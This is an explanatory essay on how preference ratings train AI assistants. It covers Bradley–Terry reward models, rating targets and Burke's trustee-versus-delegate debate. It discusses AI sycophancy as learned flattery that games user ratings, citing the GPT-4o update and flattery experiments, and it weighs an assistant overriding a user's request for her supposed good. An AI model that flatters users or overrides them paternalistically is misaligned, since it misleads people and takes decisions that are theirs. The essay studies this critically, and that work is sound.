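# Momentary approval and considered interests as targets for training AI systems

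## How ratings shape an AI assistant, and four things they could measure

Developers build an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude by training a program, called a language model, to continue text using a very large body of writing, then training it further to answer requests. Part of this further training relies on ratings. People read one answer, or compare two, and indicate what they like, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like that. People usually give these ratings within minutes of reading, so the ratings reflect what pleased them at that moment. This may differ from what serves the person who asked, or from what she would approve of a month later.

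Political theorists have long argued over the same gap in elected representation. A delegate does what constituents currently want, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what serves constituents, even when constituents currently disagree. Edmund Burke made the best-known case for the trustee role to the voters of Bristol in 1774. A developer deciding what to train an assistant on faces a similar decision, because a high rating can stand for what the user wants now, someone else's estimate of what is good for her, or something in between.

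### From a choice to a trained assistant

Preference-based training adjusts a model to produce the kind of answers that people or AI judges rated higher. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers turned to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that picking the better answer is far easier than writing a good one.

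For example, a user asks an assistant to draft an angry message to her brother, who has cancelled, for the second time, a weekend he had promised to spend looking after their father. The assistant produces two drafts. Draft A is angry throughout, and the assistant adds that she is completely right and her brother is selfish. Draft B is also angry, but the assistant warns that one sentence, about what kind of son he is, will be hard to take back. A rater reads both and picks one. The developer collects many such choices, on all kinds of requests.

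*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two separate stages of training that follow. The developer first uses the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people will rate an answer. Given a request and an answer, the reward model returns a single number, the score. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

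To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that became, according to *Lecture 8* of the course on the textbook's website, the backbone of reward modelling. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose 100 raters compare the two drafts and 73 choose Draft A. Scores of 2 for Draft A and 1 for Draft B fit that result, because the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 would fit equally well, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance that a rater chooses Draft A, and a difference of 3 in its favour gives about 95 per cent.

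The developer fits the reward model by repeatedly adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The usual penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. With the scores above, a rater who picks Draft A adds 0.31 to the total penalty and one who picks Draft B adds 1.31, so choices that the current scores make unlikely have more effect on the next adjustment. Because one network scores every request, it also scores answers that no human has read.

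That last property makes the second stage possible. The assistant writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty is weak, a 73 to 27 split among raters in favour of Draft A can produce an assistant that writes like Draft A nearly every time, rather than 73 per cent of the time, because Draft A scores higher and training keeps pushing towards it.

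Turning ratings into a reward model loses a lot of information. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on scales of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers reduce this to a choice between the two answers before they train the reward model. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so it may not be good. A rater may also prefer Draft A because it is better written, kinder to the user or shorter, and the reward model combines all of these reasons into one number.

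### Who rates, and what developers add to the ratings

Paid workers do much of the rating. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular models, typically in weekly batches over about six weeks, and that one of the smaller contracts cost around half a million dollars. Users also rate answers by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers in an app. Some companies train on the thumbs ratings, while others use them only to compare models. AI models can also rate answers, which spares developers from collecting human choices. The split between human and AI ratings in the data behind the latest models is not public.

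The annotator who compares Draft A with Draft B is usually not the woman with the brother. This is not clearly a defect. Lambert mentions an open question of method, whether the person who wrote a request should also judge the answers. The worry is that people reward answers that flatter them. A stranger has less reason to do so, but also knows nothing about the family. Neither can know what effect the message will have. The annotator moves on to the next item, the user clicks thumbs up or down with the conversation still on her screen, and an AI judge has only the text.

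By 2025 and 2026 the large developers no longer relied on ratings alone. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in May 2024 and revised it in February and April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from spring 2025, says the company starts from the principles of the Model Spec and then uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models how to apply them. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the considerations behind its reward signals include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The company adds that the relative weights of the signals shape the resulting behaviour, but it does not publish the weights. Anthropic, which makes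 Claude, describes its own document, *Claude’s Constitution*, as playing "a crucial role" in training and as the final authority over its other guidance.

Training a model towards a document does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each answer against the Model Spec five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and only a median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously. The cases are not weighted by importance, and the Model Spec had changed since the older models were trained. Another limitation is that an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models. The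 figures still suggest that written standards now influence models' behaviour but do not fully determine it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives one reason for the shortfall that bears directly on ratings, which is that training can inadvertently teach behaviour the Model Spec rules out. The standard example is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophantic, and writing an angry message on request is not sycophantic in itself. An assistant would be sycophantic if it told the user that her brother is selfish based only on her side of the story.

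When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it said the model's sycophancy went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic later measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, in a study that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise proportionate and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of these conversations overall and in 25 per cent of those about relationships.

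### Four candidate targets

A specification lets the people who write it decide some of what counts as a good answer, instead of leaving it all to raters. Both groups still need some idea of what to reward, and four candidates recur in the debate.

Momentary approval is a favourable judgement that someone gives during or just after an interaction, before anyone knows its consequences. Nearly all the ratings described so far are of this kind. A hindsight rating is a judgement that the rater gives after seeing the interaction's real or simulated consequences. Reflective endorsement is approval that a person gives, or would give, after informed and unhurried thought, whether or not any consequences have followed. Estimated interests are the model's or its developer's judgement of what is good for the person. "Considered interests" is the umbrella term for what the last three are meant to capture.

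Hindsight and reflection are different, though they are easy to confuse because both come after the interaction. A person can see how things turned out and react without thinking, or think a matter through before the outcome is known. The words "would give" in the definition of reflective endorsement also create a difficulty. Most users will never reconsider an answer, so somebody has to predict what they would think if they did. A careless prediction is hard to distinguish from an estimate of what is good for the user.

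Developers' statements draw on several of these targets and don't always separate them. In a 2025 post about ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude of a kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". The target here is reflective endorsement. Anthropic also asks Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. In practice this means using estimated interests, since Claude has to judge what that flourishing consists in. Anthropic wants Claude to do this without paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice, or making it for her, for her own good and without her consent.

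### The message case

In a third possible answer, Draft C, the assistant leaves out the anger, writes a calm message and suggests that the user wait until morning before sending anything.

Training on momentary approval would most likely reward Draft A, because she is furious, she asked for a furious message, and the assistant has taken her side. Some people would prefer Draft B even in that mood, but a developer who trains on thousands of such conversations is training on the typical reaction.

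A hindsight rating would depend on how the brother reacts. If he stops answering her calls and she rates the exchange a month later, she will probably mark Draft A down and wish she had sent the calm message. If he apologises and turns up the following weekend, she may give Draft A full marks. The assistant wrote the same words with the same information in both cases, so the rating partly measures luck.

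Suppose it is the next morning and he has not replied. She has slept, and she remembers that he mentioned trouble at work. She may still think he deserved an angry message, because reflection does not always make people milder. But she is likely to regret the sentence about what kind of son he is. On reflection, she would endorse Draft B, which gave her the message she wanted and told her which part was risky.

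A developer working from estimated interests might conclude that a lasting relationship with her brother is worth more to her than an evening's relief, and reward Draft C. That might be right, but she did not ask for Draft C, would have disliked it that evening and might still dislike it the next day. If her brother goes silent, her hindsight rating and the developer's estimate point to the same draft. If he apologises, they point to opposite drafts, and her considered view the next morning matches neither.

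### The wage case

A user who campaigns for a higher minimum wage asks the assistant a factual question, whether raising it reduces employment. The assistant could say that it doesn't and cite a few supporting studies. Or it could say that the evidence is mixed, that the effect depends a lot on the size of the increase and on what local employers already pay, and that his opponents will bring up certain findings.

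The plain no is more likely to win the campaigner's momentary approval, since it agrees with him and gives him something to use. Who the rater is matters more here than it did with the brother. A paid annotator who opposes minimum wages may prefer the mixed answer for reasons no better than the campaigner's, and a reward model fitted to many annotators will reflect whatever balance of opinion they hold.

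A user rating the answer in hindsight would have trouble identifying the relevant consequence. If he repeats the plain no in a public debate and an opponent produces a contrary study, he will rate the answer badly. If nobody challenges him and the campaign succeeds, he will rate the same one-sided answer well. Any effect on employment would take much longer to appear, and he would struggle to separate it from everything else that happened to the local economy. It would also fall largely on workers and employers who never saw the conversation and cannot rate it.

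With time to read the research, he would probably endorse the mixed answer, if only because campaigners do better when they know the weak points of their case. He might instead decide that he had always wanted an argument for his side, and that a one-sided answer would have been fine as long as the assistant labelled it as one. Either way, reflection only determines which answer he approves of, and even after careful thought he could endorse one that is wrong about whether minimum wages reduce employment.

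Which answer estimated interests favour depends on who does the estimating. OpenAI describes objectivity as ChatGPT's default, especially on topics where political viewpoints compete, with the aim of helping users explore several perspectives. Developers who train for objectivity because they think it is good for users have judged the mixed answer to be good for the campaigner, whatever he thinks of it. A different developer could decide that the campaigner's interest lies in winning, and reward the plain no. Estimated interests and momentary approval would then favour the same answer, and the campaigner's rating would not show that the developer had made a judgement on his behalf.

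## The trustee argument: serving interests rather than passing opinions

A developer who trains an assistant on estimated interests has to claim that the developer's judgment is a better guide to a user's good than her rating. Edmund Burke made the same kind of claim for his own judgment to the voters of Bristol, and six years later he had to answer to them for it. His speeches there and two American essays of 1788 set out most of the case for the trustee.

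### Burke in Bristol

Bristol elected two members of Parliament in November 1774. One of them, the merchant Henry Cruger, told the voters that his will should be subservient to theirs. As Burke understood him, Cruger also thought that voters could give their members binding instructions on how to vote.

In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke argued that a representative should use his own judgment rather than simply follow his constituents' opinions. He agreed that a representative should stay in close touch with them, give their wishes great weight and put their interest before his own comfort. But a representative also "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays his constituents if he sacrifices that judgment to their opinion. Burke granted that if government were only a contest of wills, the voters' will should win. But he thought government was a matter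 of reason, and he objected that instructions from voters settle the answer before the debate, when the people deciding may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

Burke also denied that a member serves Bristol alone. He saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest. If Bristol has an interest, or forms a hasty opinion, that conflicts with the good of the rest of the country, he thought its member should be as unwilling as any other to promote it.

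By September 1780 the voters had four complaints against Burke, and he answered them one by one in *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol*. He had seldom visited the city. He had also supported trade concessions to Ireland, a bill to limit imprisonment for debt, and a law that lifted some of the penalties on Roman Catholics.

Burke's defence of his conduct on Ireland is the clearest example of a representative acting as a trustee. By his account, Parliament dropped a modest trade measure as soon as it proved unpopular in England. The Irish then raised forty thousand armed men without the Crown's authority and cut off trade with Britain, and Parliament conceded almost everything. Burke told his constituents that he had foreseen this and had "maintained your interest, against your opinions". He said he was bound to consider their opinions, but only "such opinions as you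 and I must have five years hence".

People often paraphrase this as the opinions that voters *will* hold. Burke's "must" is stronger, because he meant opinions that events would force on everybody, including him. He believed this had already happened with the American war. The city had supported the war and he had opposed it, but time, he said, had brought them all to one opinion.

Burke defended his votes on debtors and Catholics differently. Under the old law a creditor could keep a debtor in prison for life, and a statute of 1699 set perpetual imprisonment as the punishment for saying mass. Burke based his case for changing these laws on the principle that voters cannot authorise their member to wrong other people, not on what Bristol gained. A delegate could accept that limit too, so these votes are weaker evidence on whether a trustee's judgment serves constituents better than their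 own opinions would.

The Guildhall meeting approved Burke's conduct and asked him to stand again. Three days later, after canvassing part of the city, he told the voters that he did not expect them to choose him, and withdrew. In the modern edition of *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, the editor thinks that Burke may well have been right on the issues, but that the discontent had made it impossible for him to win. Burke then accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and kept it until he retired in 1794.

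### Delay in *The Federalist*

In *The Federalist 71* (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton defended a four-year term for the president. He accepted that the "deliberate sense of the community" should govern, but did not think officials had to obey every sudden passion. People usually intend the public good, he argued, but they can be wrong about how to achieve it, and "parasites and sycophants" constantly try to mislead them. When the people's inclinations conflict with their interests, he thought officials should resist long enough to give them time for "more cool and sedate reflection".

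A long term makes it practical for a president to resist passing opinions. A president who must soon leave office or face the voters has little reason to risk their anger. With four years, he can make an unpopular decision early and still have time to persuade people that it was right. Hamilton admitted that a president's firmness would probably decline as the next election approached.

In *Federalist, no. 63*, published earlier the same month, Madison made a related case for a Senate with six-year terms. He thought that people in the grip of passion, or misled by self-interested men, may demand measures "which they themselves will afterwards be the most ready to lament and condemn". A Senate could delay such a measure until the people had recovered their judgement. His example was Athens, which sentenced citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted them statues the next. He still wrote that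 the community's considered view ought to prevail over its rulers in the end, and that in free governments it does.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Burke, Hamilton and Madison all rely on a mixture of three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that interests are distinct from opinions, that later opinion is better than present opinion, and that the representative knows better than the people he represents.

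The distinction between interests and opinions means only that people can be wrong about what is good for them. It doesn't give anyone in particular the right to correct them. A voter may misjudge what a tax will do to her business, but so may her member of Parliament.

Madison's argument depends mostly on the claim about later opinion, which doesn't require anyone to know better. A law that gives customers two weeks to cancel a purchase works even if the officials who wrote it have no idea which purchases are foolish, because the customer still decides. But time alone doesn't improve an opinion. People may calm down or learn something in the interval, but they may also forget what they knew or hear more propaganda. Madison himself warned that Americans, spread over a large territory, might stay under the influence of misrepresentations longer than the inhabitants of a small district.

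Later opinion can also mean either opinion after reflection or opinion once the results are known. Hamilton wanted people to think again before the government acted on their first impulse, so his standard is close to reflective endorsement. Burke's voters, five years later, would also know how the policy had turned out. His standard is closer to a hindsight rating, except that he had to predict that rating before he voted.

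The representative claims to know better than the voters when he makes that prediction. Burke's standard is the voters' own future opinion, which makes his formula sound modest, but until the five years are up, Burke himself says what that opinion will be. If he is wrong, he has replaced their view with his own and described it as theirs.

### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the case for the trustee needs four premises:

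1. What is good for constituents can differ from what they want.
2. A representative can tell when it does.
3. A representative who acts on that judgement, against their wishes, still respects them.
4. Some sanction restrains representatives who abuse this freedom.

If all four hold, a representative may sometimes do what constituents currently oppose, and may even have a duty to. Defenders of the delegate model have a reply to each.

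**Interests can diverge from wishes.** Hardly anyone denies this outright, but the delegate replies that trustees see the divergence too often because they mistake a different priority for an error. A Bristol merchant who opposed free trade for Ireland may have fully understood the question. Irish competition would cost him money, while the benefits of a peaceful Ireland would be spread across the empire. Burke would then have been ranking the empire's interest above the merchant's, rather than correcting the merchant's view of his own. The reply is much weaker when people agree on the goal but are wrong about how to reach it, which is the kind of mistake Hamilton described.

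The trustee argument assumes that a representative can tell what is in his constituents' interests. The best support for this is that he has more time and information than they do. The editor's foreword to *Miscellaneous Writings*, a collection of Burke's works, stresses that Burke's representative would use knowledge available only at the centre of government. A defender of the delegate view can answer that constituents also have knowledge, about their trades and their own lives, and that much of it never reaches the capital. A representative's party, patron and career can also bias his view of other people's interests. And if the problem is that voters have not heard the arguments, he could explain the arguments to them instead of deciding on their behalf.

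Burke's record gives the premise some support. He said he had seen in each British victory in America the beginnings of French and Spanish naval power, and by 1780 both countries were at war with Britain. But he chose his examples while asking for votes. Even a fair count of his successes would show only that one unusually able politician could sometimes tell what was in his constituents' interests, and the premise has to hold for ordinary members of Parliament too.

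**Acting on that judgement respects the constituent.** Burke took respect to mean honesty. In 1774 he promised the voters of Bristol that he would be a faithful friend and told them that they did not want a flatterer. The delegate replies that adults are entitled to decide their own affairs, even badly, and that an honest explanation does not give the decision back to them.

Burke could say that the voters consented, since they chose him knowing how he meant to behave. But the same voters also chose Cruger, who had offered to obey them. Their choice shows that they would accept a trustee as one of their two members, not that they agreed to let him override them on any particular question.

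**Some sanction restrains abuse.** Bristol's voters could remove Burke as their member, but the sanction was weak because a safe seat elsewhere kept him in Parliament. If the editor is right about the issues, they also punished him for judging well. Voters who punish a member for displeasing them will deter good trustees along with bad ones, unless they judge by results, which often arrive long after the vote.

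Burke thought that punishing independence would also change who stood for office. He argued that a politician who had learned to be servile towards voters would not become brave when he faced the Crown, and that demanding servility was certain to produce "cheats and hypocrites". His argument is plausible, but he had an obvious interest in making it and offered no evidence that delegates give in to the Crown more often than trustees do.

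Madison also worried that, with frequent elections, an assembly cannot answer for policies that take years to work, just as a steward hired for one year cannot fairly answer for improvements that take six. Defenders of the delegate view will reply that a longer term also gives a bad representative more time to do harm. Madison partly agreed. He wrote that representatives may betray the people, and he wanted two separate chambers to approve each law so that neither could easily betray them alone.

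### Trustees for people who cannot vote

The need for a sanction is clearest where the people concerned have no vote. Defenders of the British Parliament argued that its members represented even people who did not elect them, as long as the members shared those people's interests. This was called virtual representation. By this reasoning, Parliament represented large towns such as Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham, which elected no members of their own in the eighteenth century.

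Burke defended a version of virtual representation in a 1792 letter about the Catholics of Ireland. He wrote that it exists where those who act for a group share its interests and sympathise with its feelings, even though the group did not choose them. He thought it could even work better than actual representation, since voters may choose badly. But he said it cannot last without some basis in actual elections. He also denied that it existed for Irish Catholics, whose exclusion from the vote he wanted to relax. De Grazia's history of political representation, *Public & Republic*, treats virtual representation as an idea that the ruling classes united behind when popular movements challenged them, and counts Burke among its defenders.

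The doctrine of virtual representation had met its best-known challenge in 1765, when Parliament taxed the American colonies through the Stamp Act. Supporters of the tax argued that colonists were in the same position as the people of Manchester. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, argued that they were not in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies*. He was answering the tax's supporters, not Burke, who himself ridiculed the idea in 1775 that virtual representation could reach across the Atlantic.

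Dulany accepted that Parliament could virtually represent people in England who had no vote. They lived among voters, could become voters themselves, and paid the same taxes, so Parliament could not injure them without injuring voters too. The colonists had no such protection. A tax on America might not affect a single voter in England, and an oppressive one might even be popular there if people expected it to lower their own taxes. Dulany granted that harm to the colonies would eventually harm Britain as well, but voters could see this only through a chain of reasoning that few would bother to follow.

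Dulany also found an old precedent for asking people directly. In the reign of Edward III, when the Crown wanted help with the defence of Ireland, it summoned the English landowners with property there. It told the women among them to send deputies who could consent on their behalf, although women did not normally have their own representatives in Parliament. Dulany concluded that when a measure affects one group in particular, the relevant consent is that group's own.

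His argument allows for trustees. A trustee who bears the same burdens as the people he acts for can give them some of the protection an election would. If they can neither remove him nor count on him to share their burdens, they have only his word that he is serving their interests.

### Pitkin's middle position

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that delegate and trustee theorists each capture one part of what it means to represent someone. It is hard to say that a representative represents people if he constantly does the opposite of what they want, but one who only carries out their orders is their instrument and is not acting for them.

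In her own account, representing people means acting in their interest and being responsive to them. The representative has to use discretion and judgement, but the people represented must also be capable of acting and judging for themselves, rather than merely being taken care of. The representative and the people represented may therefore come into conflict, but this should not be normal. When it happens, the representative owes them an explanation of why their wishes do not match their interest.

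A responsive representative must be ready to respond when constituents have an opinion, and institutions must give them a way to express it. He doesn't have to poll them before every vote, since on many questions they have no opinion. The virtual representation of the American colonies lacked this responsiveness, because even if Parliament had judged the colonists' interests correctly, they had no regular means of making it respond to them.

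Pitkin traced part of Burke's confidence to his idea of an interest. Burke tended to think of broad, fairly objective interests, such as trade or agriculture, which a sensible person could identify without asking everyone involved. Later liberal writers tied interests to particular people, which gives those people a stronger claim to say what their interests are. A trustee needs to hear more from people when their interests depend more on their own aims.

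A duty to explain is weaker than a duty to obey, and a clever representative can find an explanation for nearly anything. But the duty still forbids him to override people secretly, or to claim to serve their good while acting for unrelated reasons. Burke met this duty fairly well. He published letters to Bristol on America and on Irish trade during his term, and at the Guildhall he gave his reasons to the people who could dismiss him. But he had visited the city in only two of his six years as its member, which would have made it hard to be responsive to the people there.

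### From a constituency to one user

The premise that interests can diverge from wishes applies to AI assistants largely unchanged. A user can want to hurt her brother tonight and still want to be on good terms with him next month. Burke's appeal to the nation's single interest does not apply, because the assistant is answering one person. His limit on wronging others does apply, but as a matter of justice to third parties, and it gives the assistant no special authority over what is good for the user.

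An assistant's ability to tell when a user's interests and wishes diverge depends on the subject. A model may know far more of the research on the minimum wage than the campaigner who asks about it, much as Burke's representative had heard a debate that the voters had not. But the woman writing to her brother is better informed than the model, because she has known him all her life and the model has heard only her side of one quarrel.

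The premise about respect changes most. A member of Parliament has one vote and cannot cast it both for and against a bill. In 1774 he also could not easily consult voters who were days away. An assistant rarely has to choose between the user's wishes and its own judgment, because it can give her what she asked for, tell her at once what might go wrong and leave the decision to her. Draft B does this with its warning about one sentence, while the calm Draft C overrides her request. Pitkin's duty to explain therefore applies well to assistants and takes very little effort to meet, but the permission to override applies poorly, at least where the user is the only person at risk.

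The developer's position is closer to Burke's than the assistant's is. Through training, the developer sets the assistant's tendencies in advance for many users, and cannot consult each of them about each conversation.

The premise about a sanction is the hardest to satisfy. A user can press thumbs-down or move to another product, but if her brother stops speaking to her, neither the model nor the developer shares that loss, so the shared burden that Dulany relied on is missing. Hamilton thought that an official needed years between elections to make an unpopular decision and then win people over, whereas a thumbs rating comes within minutes. Training on such ratings therefore rewards or penalizes each response before anyone has had time to find out whether it was good.

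## What a rating given on the spot measures

When a user presses thumbs-up a minute after reading an answer, she may be reporting that it helped her or choosing the kind of answer she wants. A developer can check a report against other information to see if it is wrong. Her choice can't be wrong in the same way, but it only settles matters that are hers to decide. Developers rarely say whether they interpret ratings as reports or choices.

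### Evidence or decision

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. A designer who disagrees with a rater can overrule him. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when they chose raters, they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

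When ratings are treated as evidence, raters are taken to know something that the designers don't. Their judgement matters because it may be correct, for example about a safe dose of a medicine or what a community finds offensive. When ratings are treated as authority, the judgement matters because of who the raters are, and the designers have a reason to act on it even when they think it is mistaken. Coyne compares raters with this kind of authority to a "mini-legislature". He thinks a representative group could have this authority if the designers agreed, but a single rater could not.

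Which role a rating should play depends on the question. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so ratings of an answer about it can only be evidence. The campaigner's rating is poor evidence because he wants a particular answer. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether an assistant should take a stance on politically controversial questions at all. He would mostly leave the assistant's tone to its designers, since it is their product.

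A user who rates her own conversation doesn't have Coyne's kind of authority, but she has the more familiar authority to run her own life. She can decide whether the message to her brother should be angry or calm, though she can be wrong about what it will do. Her authority ends with her own conversation. Once a developer trains on her rating, it changes the answers that other people get, even though they didn't make her choice. For them, her thumbs-up is at most evidence of what they would like or what would help them.

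Coyne thinks that when instructions are vague, some annotators will guess at company policy while others give their own opinion, and that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He leaves open whether the same confusion contributes to sycophancy. It plausibly does. A thumbs button comes with no instructions, so users may press thumbs-up to say that they like an answer, and developers then count it as evidence that the answer was good.

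### A small lead and a strong habit

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether his business plan is ready to show to a bank. A candid answer tells him that his sales forecast is too high. A flattering answer tells him that the plan is impressive and he should go ahead. On a scale from 0 to 10, the candid answer has a benefit of 6 and a pleasantness of 4. The flattering answer has a benefit of 3 and a pleasantness of 8. If raters weigh benefit and pleasantness equally, the averages are

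candid: (6 + 4) / 2 = 5

flattering: (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5

With these averages as scores, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the flattering answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62 per cent, of winning a comparison, even though it does the man half as much good as the other answer.

As with the two drafts of the message, training can exaggerate this lead. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Training that runs to its end point multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by exp(difference in score / β). If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained assistant flatters 62 per cent of the time when β is 1, 88 per cent when β is 0.25, and more than 99 per cent when β is 0.1.

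In the same calculation, a small change in what raters reward can reverse the assistant's usual behaviour. The two answers tie when raters put about 57 per cent of the weight on benefit. If they put 60 per cent on it, the candid answer scores 5.2 against 5.0 and wins 55 per cent of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the trained assistant would then be candid 88 per cent of the time.

The example assumes that raters can see the benefit, which overstates how well they can judge an answer. The man notices at once how pleasant an answer is, but he has to guess how useful it will be, since no bank has seen the plan yet. If both answers look equally useful to him, at 4.5 each, the flattering one scores 6.25, the other scores 4.25, and the flattering one wins 88 per cent of comparisons.

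### Ratings of answers that take the user's side

These figures are invented, but there is experimental evidence that people do rate flattering answers higher. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model over eight turns. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that disapproved.

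Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. Those who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses almost half a point higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the forum had decided that each of these posters had. An endorsing reply raised participants' sense of being in the right by 43 per cent in one experiment and 62 per cent in the other, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 21 and 28 per cent. These participants, too, rated the endorsing reply as better.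 Making the reply sound warm or machine-like did not significantly change its effect on how they judged the dilemma.

People who want an honest opinion can mark flattery down only if they recognise it, and participants often described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair". A news report on the research from Stanford (2026) attributes this partly to wording, because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A rater trying to reward impartial advice could easily reward that answer.

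Cheng and colleagues controlled which kind of answer each person received, so their results are good evidence that endorsement itself raised the ratings. But they compared endorsement only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral condition partly because participants often read neutral replies as endorsement. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how people would rate tactful candour, such as Draft B's warning about one sentence in an otherwise angry message.

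It is also harder to say that the endorsing answers in the live conversations were bad for people. Nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The Reddit dilemmas partly avoid this problem, but participants only imagined being in those conflicts. In all three experiments, participants gave their ratings straight away, and nobody asked them again later, when they might have made amends or decided not to.

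Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 existing AI models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences, but raised questions about the study's method. The reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. This makes the 49 per cent figure less certain but doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI answer with each other.

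### The GPT-4o update

An experiment with fixed answers cannot show what happens when a developer trains on such ratings. The best-documented case of such training is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including better use of fresher data and of the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

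OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the business-plan example, this would correspond to the weight on benefit falling below 57 per cent, which could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and usage. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

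The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new training signal. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-up ratings, it will probably earn more in a test too, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' unease was vaguer, but they were judging something other than whether they liked the answers.

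User feedback also seems to have helped expose the problem. It was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend after the release. A single thumbs-up on a flattering answer provides little information, but when very many people use the same model for two days, some will notice the pattern and complain.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates first. In its first statement, it said it would change how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which is a step towards training on later ratings.

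OpenAI also accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. In Coyne's terms, this treats ratings as evidence rather than as a decision by users. Coyne warns that a developer can appear to hand responsibility to raters while keeping most of the control, and OpenAI did not try to do this. But its account includes no figures for how much the thumbs signal contributed, and outsiders can't work it out because OpenAI introduced several changes together.

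### Approval before and after the user acts

The best large-scale evidence on thumbs ratings comes from conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower a user, meaning they could lead her to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really hers, or act in a way that doesn't fit her values. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

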